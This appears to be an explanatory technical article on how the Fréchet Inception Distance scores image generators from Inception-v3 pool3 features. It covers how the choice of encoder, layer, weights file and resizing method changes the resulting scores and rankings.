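# Inception pool3 features for judging image generators, and how the choice of encoder changes the verdict

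## What are pool3 features, and how do they become a score?

An image generator is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces new pictures resembling those in its training set. Since 2017, researchers have mostly judged whether a new generator improves on the last by a single number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. FID relies on Inception-v3, a network that Google researchers designed in 2015 to sort photographs into categories. To compute it, researchers pass a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones through the network, keep the 2,048 numbers per image from pool3, a layer near the network's end, and measure how far apart the two sets of numbers are.

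A network used this way is called an encoder, or feature extractor. It is pretrained and frozen, and it turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These numbers are called features, and the space of all such vectors is the encoder's feature space. Another encoder could replace Inception-v3, but the score would change, and sometimes the ranking of the generators would too.

### Why not compare the pixels?

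A good generator of faces produces faces that nobody has photographed. Its images have no real counterparts to compare them with one by one, so the comparison has to be between the whole distributions of generated and real images. The probability that the generator assigns to real photographs is hard to use as a score. As Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, one can usually draw samples from such a model but not compute likelihoods efficiently, and likelihoods may mislead for high-dimensional data even when they are available.

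Distances between pixels also track resemblance badly. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel flips but the picture looks the same. A plain grey rectangle would have a squared error four times smaller, because each of its pixels is off by only half the range. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) write that pixel distances are "of little value" for complex natural images. Sajjadi's group cites strong empirical evidence that comparing samples in image space can rank a worse model above a better one. Their intuition for using features is that the comparison should depend much more on statistical regularities in the images than on random artefacts of the generating process.

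Size is also a problem. A 299×299 colour image consists of 268,203 numbers. A table of how each number varies with every other would have about 36 billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from any ordinary dataset.

People can judge generated images by looking at them. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to tell generated images from real ones. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a generator that trains against a second network whose task is to tell its images from real ones.) The results varied with the set-up of the task and the annotators' motivation, and they changed drastically once annotators received feedback on their mistakes, because they learned to spot the flaws. An automatic score at least gives the same result each time, provided everyone runs it the same way.

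Encoders can avoid the problem of comparing images by their pixels. Two photographs of the same breed of dog in different poses share few pixel values, but a network that can name the breed must at some point turn both into similar numbers. FID is used in the hope that these numbers also capture what matters for judging a generator.

### One image through Inception-v3

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues trained the Inception network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,300 training images in each (*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, 2015). The classifier has fewer than 25 million adjustable weights. Its first choice was wrong for 21.2% of test photographs, and its top five choices did not include the right class for 5.6%.

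An image enters at a fixed size of 299×299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A generator whose output is 256×256 or 1024×1024 therefore needs a resizing step first, and the choice of resizing software affects the score. After that come the convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights (3×3 in the first layers) over its input and computes a weighted sum at every position, and the network then sets negative sums to zero. Each grid of weights produces one map of responses, and a layer contains many grids, so the image turns into a stack of maps. Most of the network consists of "Inception modules", which run several convolutions of different shapes side by side and stack the results. As the data move through the network, the maps become coarser and more numerous:

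| Stage | Size of the result | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Resized image | 299×299×3 | 268,203 |
| Six convolutions and one pooling step | 35×35×288 | 352,800 |
| Three Inception modules | 17×17×768 | 221,952 |
| Five more modules | 8×8×1280 | 81,920 |
| Two more modules | 8×8×2048 | 131,072 |
| Average over the 8×8 positions (pool3) | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Affine step (logits) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
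| Softmax (class probabilities) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The row that matters here is the average. The last modules deliver 2,048 maps, each with 64 positions, and each map records how strongly some learned pattern occurs in different parts of the image. Pooling replaces each map by its mean. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at position (i, j), the k-th pool3 feature is

fₖ = (1/64) · Σ Aₖ(i, j), summed over all 64 positions.

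Averaging discards the position of a response within the map, because a strong response in one corner gives the same mean as an equally strong one in the centre. The resized image had about 131 times as many numbers as remain after this step. Pool3 features are never negative, because the network sets negative values to zero before averaging. Bińkowski's group found that about 2% of the features are typically exactly zero.

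One more step separates these features from a verdict about the class. The network multiplies the 2,048 numbers by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. Mathematicians call such a step affine. It yields 1,000 class scores, the logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀. The softmax formula then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zᵢ), summed over all 1,000 classes.

FID uses the pool3 features directly and needs neither the logits nor the probabilities. But the logits are only one step after pool3, and this affects what the features contain. Training required only that weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers separate the ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) argue that pool3 features therefore correspond almost directly to those classes. They often call these features "pre-logits".

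### From feature vectors to a distance

After this pass, a dataset of images is a cloud of points in 2,048 dimensions. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) defines FID as a distance between two such clouds. Two distributions are equal if the averages of a rich enough family of functions agree on both. Polynomials of the features are one such family, and their averages are called moments. "For practical reasons" the paper keeps only the first two: the mean of each feature, and the covariances, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian, or bell curve, has the highest entropy and so adds the fewest further assumptions. The paper therefore treats each cloud as a Gaussian and measures the distance between the two Gaussians.

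Write m and C for the mean vector and covariance matrix of the real features, and m′ and C′ for those of the generated ones. The Fréchet distance (FD) is then

FD = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½).

The first term compares the centres of the two clouds by squaring the difference in mean for each feature and adding up the 2,048 squares. The second term compares their shapes. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(C) is the total variance of the real features. The matrix (CC′)^½ gives CC′ when multiplied by itself. If C and C′ are equal, the second term is zero. For a single feature with standard deviations σ and σ′, it reduces to σ² + σ′² − 2σσ′, which is (σ − σ′)². For uncorrelated features, it is the sum of these squares.

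The distance also depends on correlations between features. Suppose two features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets, but correlate at 0.8 in the generated images and not at all in the real ones. Each feature matches on its own, but the distance is about 0.42 because the correlations differ.

The formula above gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians. To move the generated vectors onto the real ones, each generated vector is paired with a real one, and the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance between partners that any pairing can achieve. Most other pairs of distributions have no simple formula for it. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the formula to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who treated the one-dimensional case, and to later work by Dowson and Landau, who extended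 it to many dimensions. Papers report the squared value, not its square root, which is the distance itself.

Real pool3 features are not Gaussian, since they are never negative and a bell curve always extends below zero. Wu calls FID a "Gaussian proxy" and cites a result that the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least as large as the value the formula gives from their means and covariances. So even when FID is small, the true distance can be large. For example, a feature might equal 0 in half of the real images and 2 in the other half, which gives it a mean and standard deviation of 1. A generator whose values for this feature followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a distance of zero on it, although about two thirds of its images would fall between 0 and 2, where no real image lies.

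Heusel's group passed all the training images through Inception-v3 once and computed m and C. The covariance matrix C has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which is manageable. They then had the generator produce 50,000 images, passed these through the same network, computed m′ and C′, and applied the formula. Using 50,000 images has become the convention, and papers need to follow it because the estimate changes with the number of images. As an example of typical values, Heusel's new training rule lowered the best FID of an early GAN from 21.4 to 12.5 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

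### Other scores from the same network

The *Inception Score* is a year older than FID and uses class probabilities instead of pool3 features. Salimans and colleagues reasoned that an image of a recognisable object should be classified confidently, while the full set of images should spread over many classes. The score is the exponential of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between each image's class probabilities and the average over all images. A higher score is better, and the calculation uses no real images.

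Bińkowski and colleagues' *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID) also uses pool3 features, but doesn't assume that they follow a Gaussian distribution. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors x and y by k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³, where xᵀy is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features. KID is the average similarity within the generated set, plus the average within the real set, minus twice the average across the two. If both sets come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average. Because of the cube, KID also compares the skewness of the distributions. Its estimate is correct on average at any sample size, so it can come out slightly below zero. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which applies KID to predicted microscope images, notes this. It also notes that the cubic kernel compares moments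 only up to the third, so a low KID doesn't guarantee that the predictions cover everything in the real data.

*Precision and recall* give a generator two scores instead of one. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall is the share of the real variety that the generator can reproduce. Sajjadi and colleagues showed why both are useful by comparing two GANs trained on handwritten digits. The GANs had nearly the same FID, 32 and 29, but one produced realistic digits and left out some of the ten, while the other produced poor digits that seemed to cover all ten. The researchers' method sorts the pool3 vectors of the real and generated images into 20 clusters and compares how the two sets are distributed across them.

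The nearest-neighbour definitions of precision and recall come from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019). Each real vector is the centre of a ball that reaches to its third-nearest neighbour among the real vectors. Precision is the fraction of generated vectors that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the fraction of real vectors that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated vectors. The paper uses 50,000 images of each kind. Its default encoder is VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, but it reports very similar results with Inception-v3.

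### What the encoder contributes

An example with two features shows how much the score depends on the encoder. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, the real images have means (0, 0) and standard deviations (1, 1), and the generated images have means (1, 0) and standard deviations (2, 1). In the first feature, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 1, so the Fréchet distance is 1² + 1² = 2. An encoder that measured only the second feature would give a distance of 0 for the same images.

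An encoder that keeps only the second feature gives a distance of 0, a perfect score, for the same generator and images. If an encoder keeps both features but multiplies them by 10, the means differ by 10 and so do the standard deviations. The distance is then 100 + 100 = 200, even though the images are no worse. The encoder therefore determines which differences affect the score, and on what scale.

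Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies every score by 100, so the order of generators stays the same. Changing the features' relative scale can reverse that order. A second generator with means (0, 1.2) and standard deviations (1, 1) has a distance of 1.2² = 1.44, which is better than the first generator's 2. If an encoder doubles the second feature and leaves the first unchanged, the first generator still scores 2, but the second scores 2.4² = 5.76 and ranks below it. Both encoders are mathematically valid, but they weight two kinds of error differently, and deciding which weighting is better requires an outside standard, such as human judgement.

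The other scores depend on the encoder differently. Nearest-neighbour precision and recall change when an encoder drops a feature or stretches one relative to another, but not when all features grow tenfold, because the balls then grow along with the distances.

The weighting comes from how the encoder was trained. A *supervised* encoder learns to predict labels assigned by people, as Inception-v3 did with the ImageNet classes. A *self-supervised* encoder learns from images without labels, for instance by giving matching features to two altered views of one picture. An *image-text* encoder learns to match pictures with their captions. In 2022, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the same generators with encoders of all three kinds: ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier; SwAV, which is self-supervised; and CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. The generators were versions of StyleGAN2,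 a GAN from NVIDIA, each trained on a different set of photographs.

| Encoder | Kind | Faces (FFHQ) | Cats (LSUN Cat) | Dogs (AFHQ-v2 Dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | supervised | 5.30 | 8.25 | 10.25 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 6.11 | 12.33 | 13.71 |
| SwAV | self-supervised | 1.42 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| CLIP | image-text | 2.76 | 8.94 | 4.25 |

The paper states that values from different feature spaces are not comparable, so the face generator's 1.42 under SwAV is not a better score than its 5.30 under Inception-v3. No fixed conversion factor would make them comparable, because the distance grows about 1.6 times from faces to cats under Inception-v3 and 3.2 times under CLIP. The order can change too. Both supervised encoders place the dog generator further from its training data than the cat generator, while the other two place it closer. Nobody needs to rank a dog generator against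 a cat generator, and these two also differ in image resolution and training. But the example shows that the choice of encoder can change which of two distances is larger, and rankings of generators on the same dataset depend on that order.

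## Why did Inception features become the default?

Inception-v3 came into use for judging generated images as a replacement for paid annotators. Salimans and colleagues had found that annotators' judgments changed with the way the task was set up, and in 2016 they proposed an automatic score instead. They ran their generated images through a publicly available copy of the classifier and computed the Inception Score from the class probabilities. A year later, Heusel and colleagues used the same network for FID. Neither paper reports a comparison with another encoder.

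### The 2016 score and its check against people

Salimans's group suggested that human vision is "strongly attuned to image statistics" that help identify the object in a picture, and presumably less sensitive to local details that matter little for recognising it. If so, a classifier-based score that rewards recognisable objects should agree with human judgments.

They checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Annotators saw an equal mix of real photographs and images from the researchers' best generator, and sorted 78.7% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the images that scored best were harder to tell from photographs. The researchers also trained generators without some of their new techniques, and the scores matched their own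 impression of the images. Real photographs scored highest, and generators that had partly collapsed, so that they kept producing much the same image, scored low.

The evidence that the score measures quality in general is weak, since it comes from a single dataset and partly from the researchers' own opinion. The researchers could sort more than 95% of the images correctly themselves, so the annotators had missed many visible flaws. The paper recommends the score only as a "rough guide" and warns against training a generator to maximise it, because that would lead to adversarial examples, images that exploit weaknesses of the classifier.

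### From class probabilities to pool3

The Inception Score does not compare generated images with the real images that the generator is supposed to imitate. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that a generator that produced only one convincing image per class could get a perfect score. Heusel's group added a comparison with real images and used the last pooling layer instead of the class probabilities, "in order to obtain vision-relevant features".

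To test FID, they damaged real photographs by known amounts and checked whether the score got worse. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all of the roughly 200,000 celebrity photographs in CelebA, then drew 50,000 of these at random and disturbed them in six ways, each at four levels:

| Disturbance | What changes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Share of random noise blended into the image | 0, 25, 50, 75% |
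| Gaussian blur | Width of the smoothing filter | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Size of five rectangles at random places, relative to the image | 0, 25, 50, 75% |
| Swirl | Strength of a whirlpool distortion around the centre | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper | Share of pixels turned black or white | 0, 10, 20, 30% |
| Contamination | Share of faces replaced by ImageNet photographs | 0, 25, 50, 75% |

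A higher Inception Score is better and a higher FID is worse, so the researchers subtracted the Inception Score from its largest possible value. Both measures should then rise as the images become more damaged. FID rose steadily for all six disturbances. The measure based on the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell, meaning that more heavily damaged images scored better.

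Contamination shows how this could happen. The added photographs were drawn evenly from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the classifier was trained to recognise. Mixing them into a set of faces should make its predictions more confident and more varied, and the Inception Score rewards both. FID compares the mixture with real faces, so the ImageNet photographs worsen the score.

Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the six tests in 2018 with a slightly different set-up. They disturbed the 160,000 training images of CelebA and compared them with 20,000 test images. FID again behaved well, but the Inception Score worsened steadily for more of the disturbances than Heusel's group had found. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. They concluded that the Inception Score's erratic behaviour may depend heavily on the exact experimental setting. Heusel's original test also had no human raters. It showed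 that FID responds to obvious damage such as swirls and black rectangles, but a generator's mistakes may look quite different.

An experiment by Sajjadi and colleagues gives a clearer reason to prefer FID. They took real images from five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target and compared them with sets containing one to ten classes. The Inception Score generally kept improving as they added classes, even after all five target classes were present. FID got worse both when target classes were missing and when extra ones were added.

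Researchers quickly switched from the Inception Score to FID. In March 2018, nine months after Heusel's paper, *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* described the Inception Score as the most widely used metric of the previous two years and FID as "far better". It also presented cases in which FID disagreed with human judgement.

### New formulas on the same features

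Critics of FID soon proposed other scores, but they mostly changed the formula and kept the encoder. Bińkowski's group objected that FID estimates from small samples are too high on average, by an amount that differs between generators. In a simulation with 2,048 artificial features, one distribution had a true distance of 1,123.0 from the target and a better one had 1,114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates were about 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the ranking was wrong in all 100 repetitions. The ranking became correct at 100,000 samples. The estimates varied very little between repetitions, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the error. The group proved that no formula for estimating FID from a finite sample can remove this bias for all distributions.

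KID, their remedy, uses the same pool3 features. They replaced the encoder only for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where they used a small digit classifier. For ordinary photographs, people had little reason to switch to KID because, according to Sajjadi's group, it ranks generators almost exactly as FID does.

Sajjadi and colleagues also kept pool3 for their version of precision and recall, although their method does not require Inception-v3. It needs "only a meaningful embedding", and they also applied it to generated text. Many researchers now compute the later nearest-neighbour version with evaluation code that Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021 alongside ADM, a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps). That code uses Inception features instead of the VGG-16 features used in the original nearest-neighbour version.

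### The technical reasons

By 2017, features from image classifiers had worked well in neighbouring fields. Researchers were using VGG features to train programs that transfer artistic styles or sharpen low-resolution pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) tested how well such features track perceived similarity. Participants saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. The full dataset contains 484,000 human judgements.

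A measure's score on each example was the share of people who agreed with it. People would score 73.9%, because they often disagree with each other. Plain pixel distance scored 63.2%, and SSIM, a popular hand-designed measure, scored 63.1%. Three ImageNet classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. The best of them closed about half of the gap between pixel distance and people.

These results support the general idea behind FID, but Inception-v3 was not one of the three classifiers. Zhang's group also compared pairs of patches, using several layers and keeping positions, whereas FID compares whole sets of images using one layer that averages over positions. The best self-supervised networks did about as well as the classifiers. Networks with random weights did much worse, so some training mattered, but training on ImageNet labels did not seem to be necessary.

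Pool3 is also small enough that 50,000 images can estimate its covariance matrix reasonably well. Without the final averaging step, the same layer would give 131,072 numbers per image and a covariance matrix with about 8.6 billion distinct entries. Because 50,000 images is fewer than the number of features, many directions would appear to have no variation. More features also take longer to process. Bińkowski's group gives the computing time as proportional to nd² + d³ for n images and d features, so doubling the number of features makes the first term four times as large and the second eight times.

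Lucic's group tested whether the choice of network mattered by computing FID for many GANs trained on CelebA, once with Inception-v3 and once with a 4,096-number layer of VGG. For generators with an FID below 200, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9, where 1 would mean an identical order. The group took this as encouragement to keep using pool3. But VGG is also an ImageNet classifier, and they noted that a network trained for a different task might give another result. The range of FIDs was also wide, and two encoders can agree on which of two generators is far worse but still disagree about two good ones.

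*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) called the choice of feature space "crucial". It tested features from VGG, Inception, a network with random weights, and a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator. That classifier also separated real from generated images well, but the study did not consider it practical because it requires labels for every new dataset, which an already trained ImageNet classifier does not.

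### The practical reasons

None of these technical arguments is a reason to choose Inception-v3 over the other ImageNet classifiers available in 2017. Its advantage was that Salimans's group had already pointed readers to a public weights file, dated 5 December 2015, and promised code to go with it. Heusel's group could follow the same procedure and read out a different layer. Other programmers then adapted FID to their own tools. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) cites a public version for PyTorch, a popular neural network library, with an access date of April 2018.

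The real images need to pass through the network only once. After that, a file containing the mean and covariance of their features can replace the dataset. For ImageNet, this replaces 1,281,167 images with about 2.1 million distinct numbers. Anyone who downloads the file can score a new generator without needing the images, and two teams that use it compare their generators against the same reference statistics.

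FID took little enough compute to run during training. Heusel's group computed it every 1,000 updates for one type of GAN. Lucic's group tried 100 training settings for each of eight kinds of generator on four datasets, and measured FID every five passes through the training data. Paid annotators could hardly have judged that many generators.

### The case for keeping the default

The main argument for continuing to use Inception features is comparability. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) used the same Inception features and reference statistics as earlier work "to ensure comparability". This allowed its results to be compared with scores copied from other publications, including the 4.59 that a version of ADM achieved in 2021 with 250 steps per image. With a new encoder, someone would have to obtain each old generator, produce 50,000 images and score them again, which is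 impossible for generators that nobody released.

Each paper that reports FID also adds a score for later work to compare against, which gives researchers more reason to keep using it. But the scores are comparable only if everyone follows the same procedure. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) found that researchers were already using different procedures a year after FID appeared. Some compared 50,000 generated images with 50,000 training images, others 5,000 generated images with 10,000 test images, and others 10,000 with 10,000. In some cases the resulting scores differed by more than 10%.

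Even the distance between two sets of real photographs varied from paper to paper. Lucic's group reported 5.19 between 10,000 training and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, while Bińkowski's group reported about 8.1, though they drew their samples somewhat differently. The 2018 study argued for using test images as the reference. For ImageNet, researchers now usually use the training set.

Researchers now work hard to match each other's procedures. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses reference statistics from earlier projects where they exist. For four comparisons there were none, so the paper computes them from the training sets, preparing every image as the earlier work did. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) uses one copy of Inception with the ADM reference statistics for ImageNet and another copy, with different statistics, for CIFAR-10.

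Comparability is a good reason to report FID, but it doesn't show that FID measures quality well, since a score can be consistent for a decade and still favor the wrong image properties. Comparability also doesn't justify reporting FID alone, because running the same 50,000 images through a second encoder takes little extra compute.

### What new generators report in 2026

Papers still usually report FID on Inception features as their headline result. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) puts the number in its title. Vashist and Li (2026) report an FID of 2.56 for a one-step generator in the abstract of *ROMS-IMLE*. They also used FID to choose among designs. On about 1,000 flower photographs, supervising every stage of the generator lowered FID from 62.61 to 31.24, and a training loss less sensitive to outliers then lowered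 it to 13.90.

*Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) follows the standard procedure of comparing 50,000 generated images with the ImageNet training set, citing earlier work as the reason. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) uses the ADM code and reference images, so all its measures of generation quality come from Inception-v3, including the Inception Score, which Salimans's group introduced in 2016.

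Some teams now add scores from other encoders. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* also reports FD-DINOv2, the Fréchet distance on features from a self-supervised network. *AdvFD* (2026) and *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) add averages over several encoders. All three still report FID, and most of the averages include Inception-v3, though *AdvFD* reports one without it.

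## How much do the layer, the weights file and the resizing change the score?

Two FID scores may not be comparable even if both use Inception-v3. The features can come from different layers, several weights files share the name Inception-v3, and programs differ in how they resize images to 299×299 pixels. Any of these differences can change the score by more than the typical gap between two good generators.

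### Taking features from an earlier layer

FID software usually lets users read out features at four places, called taps. One PyTorch version, pytorch-fid, identifies each tap by its number of features. Lightning AI's *Frechet Inception Distance (FID)*, the manual page for the TorchMetrics library, lists the same four.

| Features | Place in the network | Size of each map | Pixels that can affect one value | Distinct covariance entries |
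|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | First max pooling | 73×73 | 15×15 | 2,080 |
| 192 | Second max pooling | 35×35 | 31×31 | 18,528 |
| 768 | Just before the auxiliary classifier | 17×17 | Whole image | 295,296 |
| 2,048 | Final average pooling (pool3) | 8×8 | Whole image | 2,098,176 |

Max pooling shrinks a map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The auxiliary classifier is a side branch that helps during training. At the first three taps, the software averages each map over all its positions, as the network does at pool3.

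A value at the first tap depends on a patch of 15×15 pixels, about 0.25% of the image. It can register an edge, a colour or fine grain, but not a face. After averaging, the 64 numbers describe how much of each small pattern the image contains. Cutting a photograph into large tiles and shuffling them would hardly change these numbers. At the last two taps, a value can depend on the whole picture, and training to separate the ImageNet classes shaped the final maps most directly. Going from pool3 to the logits, one step further, makes little difference.

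An example in the TorchMetrics manual shows why scores from different taps are not comparable. It creates 100 images whose pixels take random values from 0 to 199, and another 100 with values from 100 to 254. Both sets are noise and differ only in brightness and contrast. The distance between them at the 64-feature tap is 12.64, close to the 12.5 that Heusel's group reached on celebrity faces with pool3. The similarity is meaningless because the distance is a sum over features, so it depends on how many there are and how widely they vary, as well as on what they respond to.

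Lower layers are useful for datasets with fewer than 2,048 images, which are too small to give a full-rank pool3 covariance matrix. But according to the pytorch-fid documentation, scores from these layers may no longer correlate with visual quality.

### Keeping the positions: spatial FID

Whether to average over positions is a separate choice from which layer to use. *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (Nash, Menick and colleagues, 2021) introduced spatial FID, or sFID, which skips the averaging. It takes only the first seven maps from a layer in the middle of the network, where each map has 17×17 positions, and joins their values into one vector of 17×17×7 = 2,023 numbers, close to the 2,048 of pool3. The Fréchet formula stays the same.

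Pooling can miss differences in where a feature appears. Suppose one map equals 1 in its top eight rows and 0 elsewhere for every real image, but equals 1 in its bottom eight rows and 0 elsewhere for every generated image, as if the generator had drawn everything upside down. Both averages are 8/17, so after pooling this map contributes nothing to the distance. Without pooling, 272 of the 289 positions differ by 1, so the map contributes 272.

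The two scores can disagree about real generators too. DCTransformer is the generator that Nash's group built:

| Dataset | Generator | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | StyleGAN | 4.39 | 11.57 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | DCTransformer | 13.06 | 9.44 |
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep | 6.59 | 6.66 |
| ImageNet | VQ-VAE2 | 31.11 | 17.38 |
| ImageNet | DCTransformer | 36.51 | 8.24 |

Across five datasets, DCTransformer came first on three by sFID but on only one by FID. Nash's group describes its images as diverse, with realistic textures, but less reliably coherent than those of GANs. The sFID result is surprising because that score keeps positions, and incoherence comes partly from misplaced parts. The seven feature maps used in sFID may respond more to texture than to objects. Nash's group chose the number of maps to match the size of pool3, so there is no particular reason to think that these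 maps capture what people care about.

Another of their results makes it hard to treat sFID as a measure of quality. They shrank ImageNet validation photographs and used DCTransformer to enlarge them eightfold. The enlarged images had an sFID of 11.06 and the original photographs had 14.06, so the originals scored worse. FID ranked the originals as better, with 5.72 compared with 9.98 for the enlarged images.

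Papers in 2026 still report sFID, but they describe the layer differently. Nash's group used "mixed_6/conv". *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* (2026) refers to "mixed-6/7 layers", and *TerraDiT-Ω* (2026), which generates satellite images, takes seven maps from the layer PyTorch calls Mixed_6e. The original FID code ran in TensorFlow, which labels the modules differently from PyTorch, so similar names don't guarantee the same layer.

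### Several files called Inception-v3

Even at pool3, the features depend on which weights file the software loads. The original FID code uses the TensorFlow file of 5 December 2015, which Salimans's group had pointed to. According to pytorch-fid's *FID Inception weights*, the model that comes with PyTorch derives from a different TensorFlow file, dated 1 March 2016. Google's TensorFlow-Slim library has distributed a third file under the same name, dated 28 August 2016.

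The network's design also varies slightly. The developers of torch-fidelity, another PyTorch library, note that TensorFlow's version differs from both the published design and PyTorch's copy. To load the 2015 weights into PyTorch's network, code on deepimagination.cc swaps nine Inception modules for modified ones and raises the number of classes from 1,000 to 1,008.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same two StyleGAN2 generators with the TensorFlow and PyTorch Inception networks. For faces, FID was 5.30 with TensorFlow and 3.69 with PyTorch. For cats, it was 8.25 and 6.64. Repeated measurements varied by only about 0.05 or less, too little to explain the gaps. Both gaps are 1.61, but two generators are too few to justify converting other scores by subtracting a constant. The researchers warn that such gaps are large enough to be mistaken for state-of-the-art performance, and that only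 the official TensorFlow network gives comparable results.

Anyone can compute the original score in PyTorch, provided the library loads the right weights file. The torch-fidelity library uses pytorch-fid's conversion of the 2015 weights and copies the original resizing. In its developers' tests on samples of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, its FID differed from TensorFlow's by about one part in a million.

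Which weights file is used depends on the library's defaults. TorchMetrics loads the original weights, while TorchEval loads PyTorch's own, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torcheval.metrics.image.fid*. Both libraries call their function FrechetInceptionDistance, and both return a distance based on 2,048 features. Someone who switches from one to the other could see FID drop by a quarter or so and mistake this for an improvement in the generator.

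### Shrinking the images

A 1024×1024 face image has to shrink by a factor of about 3.4 to fit Inception-v3. To shrink it properly, the software must blur the image enough that each new pixel reflects all the old pixels it replaces. Otherwise fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns, called aliasing. The blur should widen as the shrinking factor grows. At a factor of 4, a correct bilinear filter (one that gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones) averages eight old pixels along each axis. A fixed-width filter averages only two, and at odd factors such as 3 or 5 it copies a single pixel.

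*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the usual TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID resized images with fixed-width filters, whereas the Python image library PIL adjusts the width. The paper measured the effect on FID using real faces from FFHQ and generated faces from StyleGAN2. The real faces were resized with PIL's bicubic filter for the first two columns of scores, and both the real and generated faces were resized with the same function for the last column.

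| Resizing function | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, reference resized with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2, same function for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

In the first column, both sets contain the same photographs, so any FID above zero comes from resizing alone. Shrinking one set with PyTorch's function instead of PIL's gives an FID of 4.36, more than the 2.98 between real faces and StyleGAN2's. The second column gives the FID a team would get if it downloaded reference statistics and then processed its own images with another library. With PyTorch's function, FID rises from 2.98 to 7.45 for the same generator. Parmar and colleagues note that recent methods on FFHQ typically differed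 by less than 1.

Using one function for both sets avoids the mismatch, but then the crudest function gives the best score. The same happened on three other datasets, where using nearest-pixel resizing instead of PIL bicubic lowered FID from 65.32 to 55.09 on MetFaces, from 5.13 to 4.80 on cats and from 20.16 to 18.25 on dogs. Crude resizing probably improves the score because it destroys detail in both the real and generated images, including some that would have distinguished them.

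The method used to shrink training images also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ from 1024 to 256 pixels in four ways and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. Generators trained on properly resized images had an average FID of 6.21, while those trained on the nearest-pixel version, which has visible flaws, reached 4.82. A team could therefore improve its FID by preparing its training data badly. The researchers suggest that careful resizing preserves more information, which makes the distribution harder for the generator to imitate.

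The group found that the choice of resizing function could change which model scored best, both among checkpoints of one image-translation network and among several methods trained on only 2,000 faces.

The final step enlarges 256×256 generated images, so it doesn't cause this kind of aliasing. Aliasing can still come from how people shrank the original photographs to 256 pixels. Enlarging can cause a different problem, because programs line up the corners of the old and new pixel grids differently. According to torch-fidelity's developers, this matters most for large enlargements, such as CIFAR-10's from 32 to 299 pixels.

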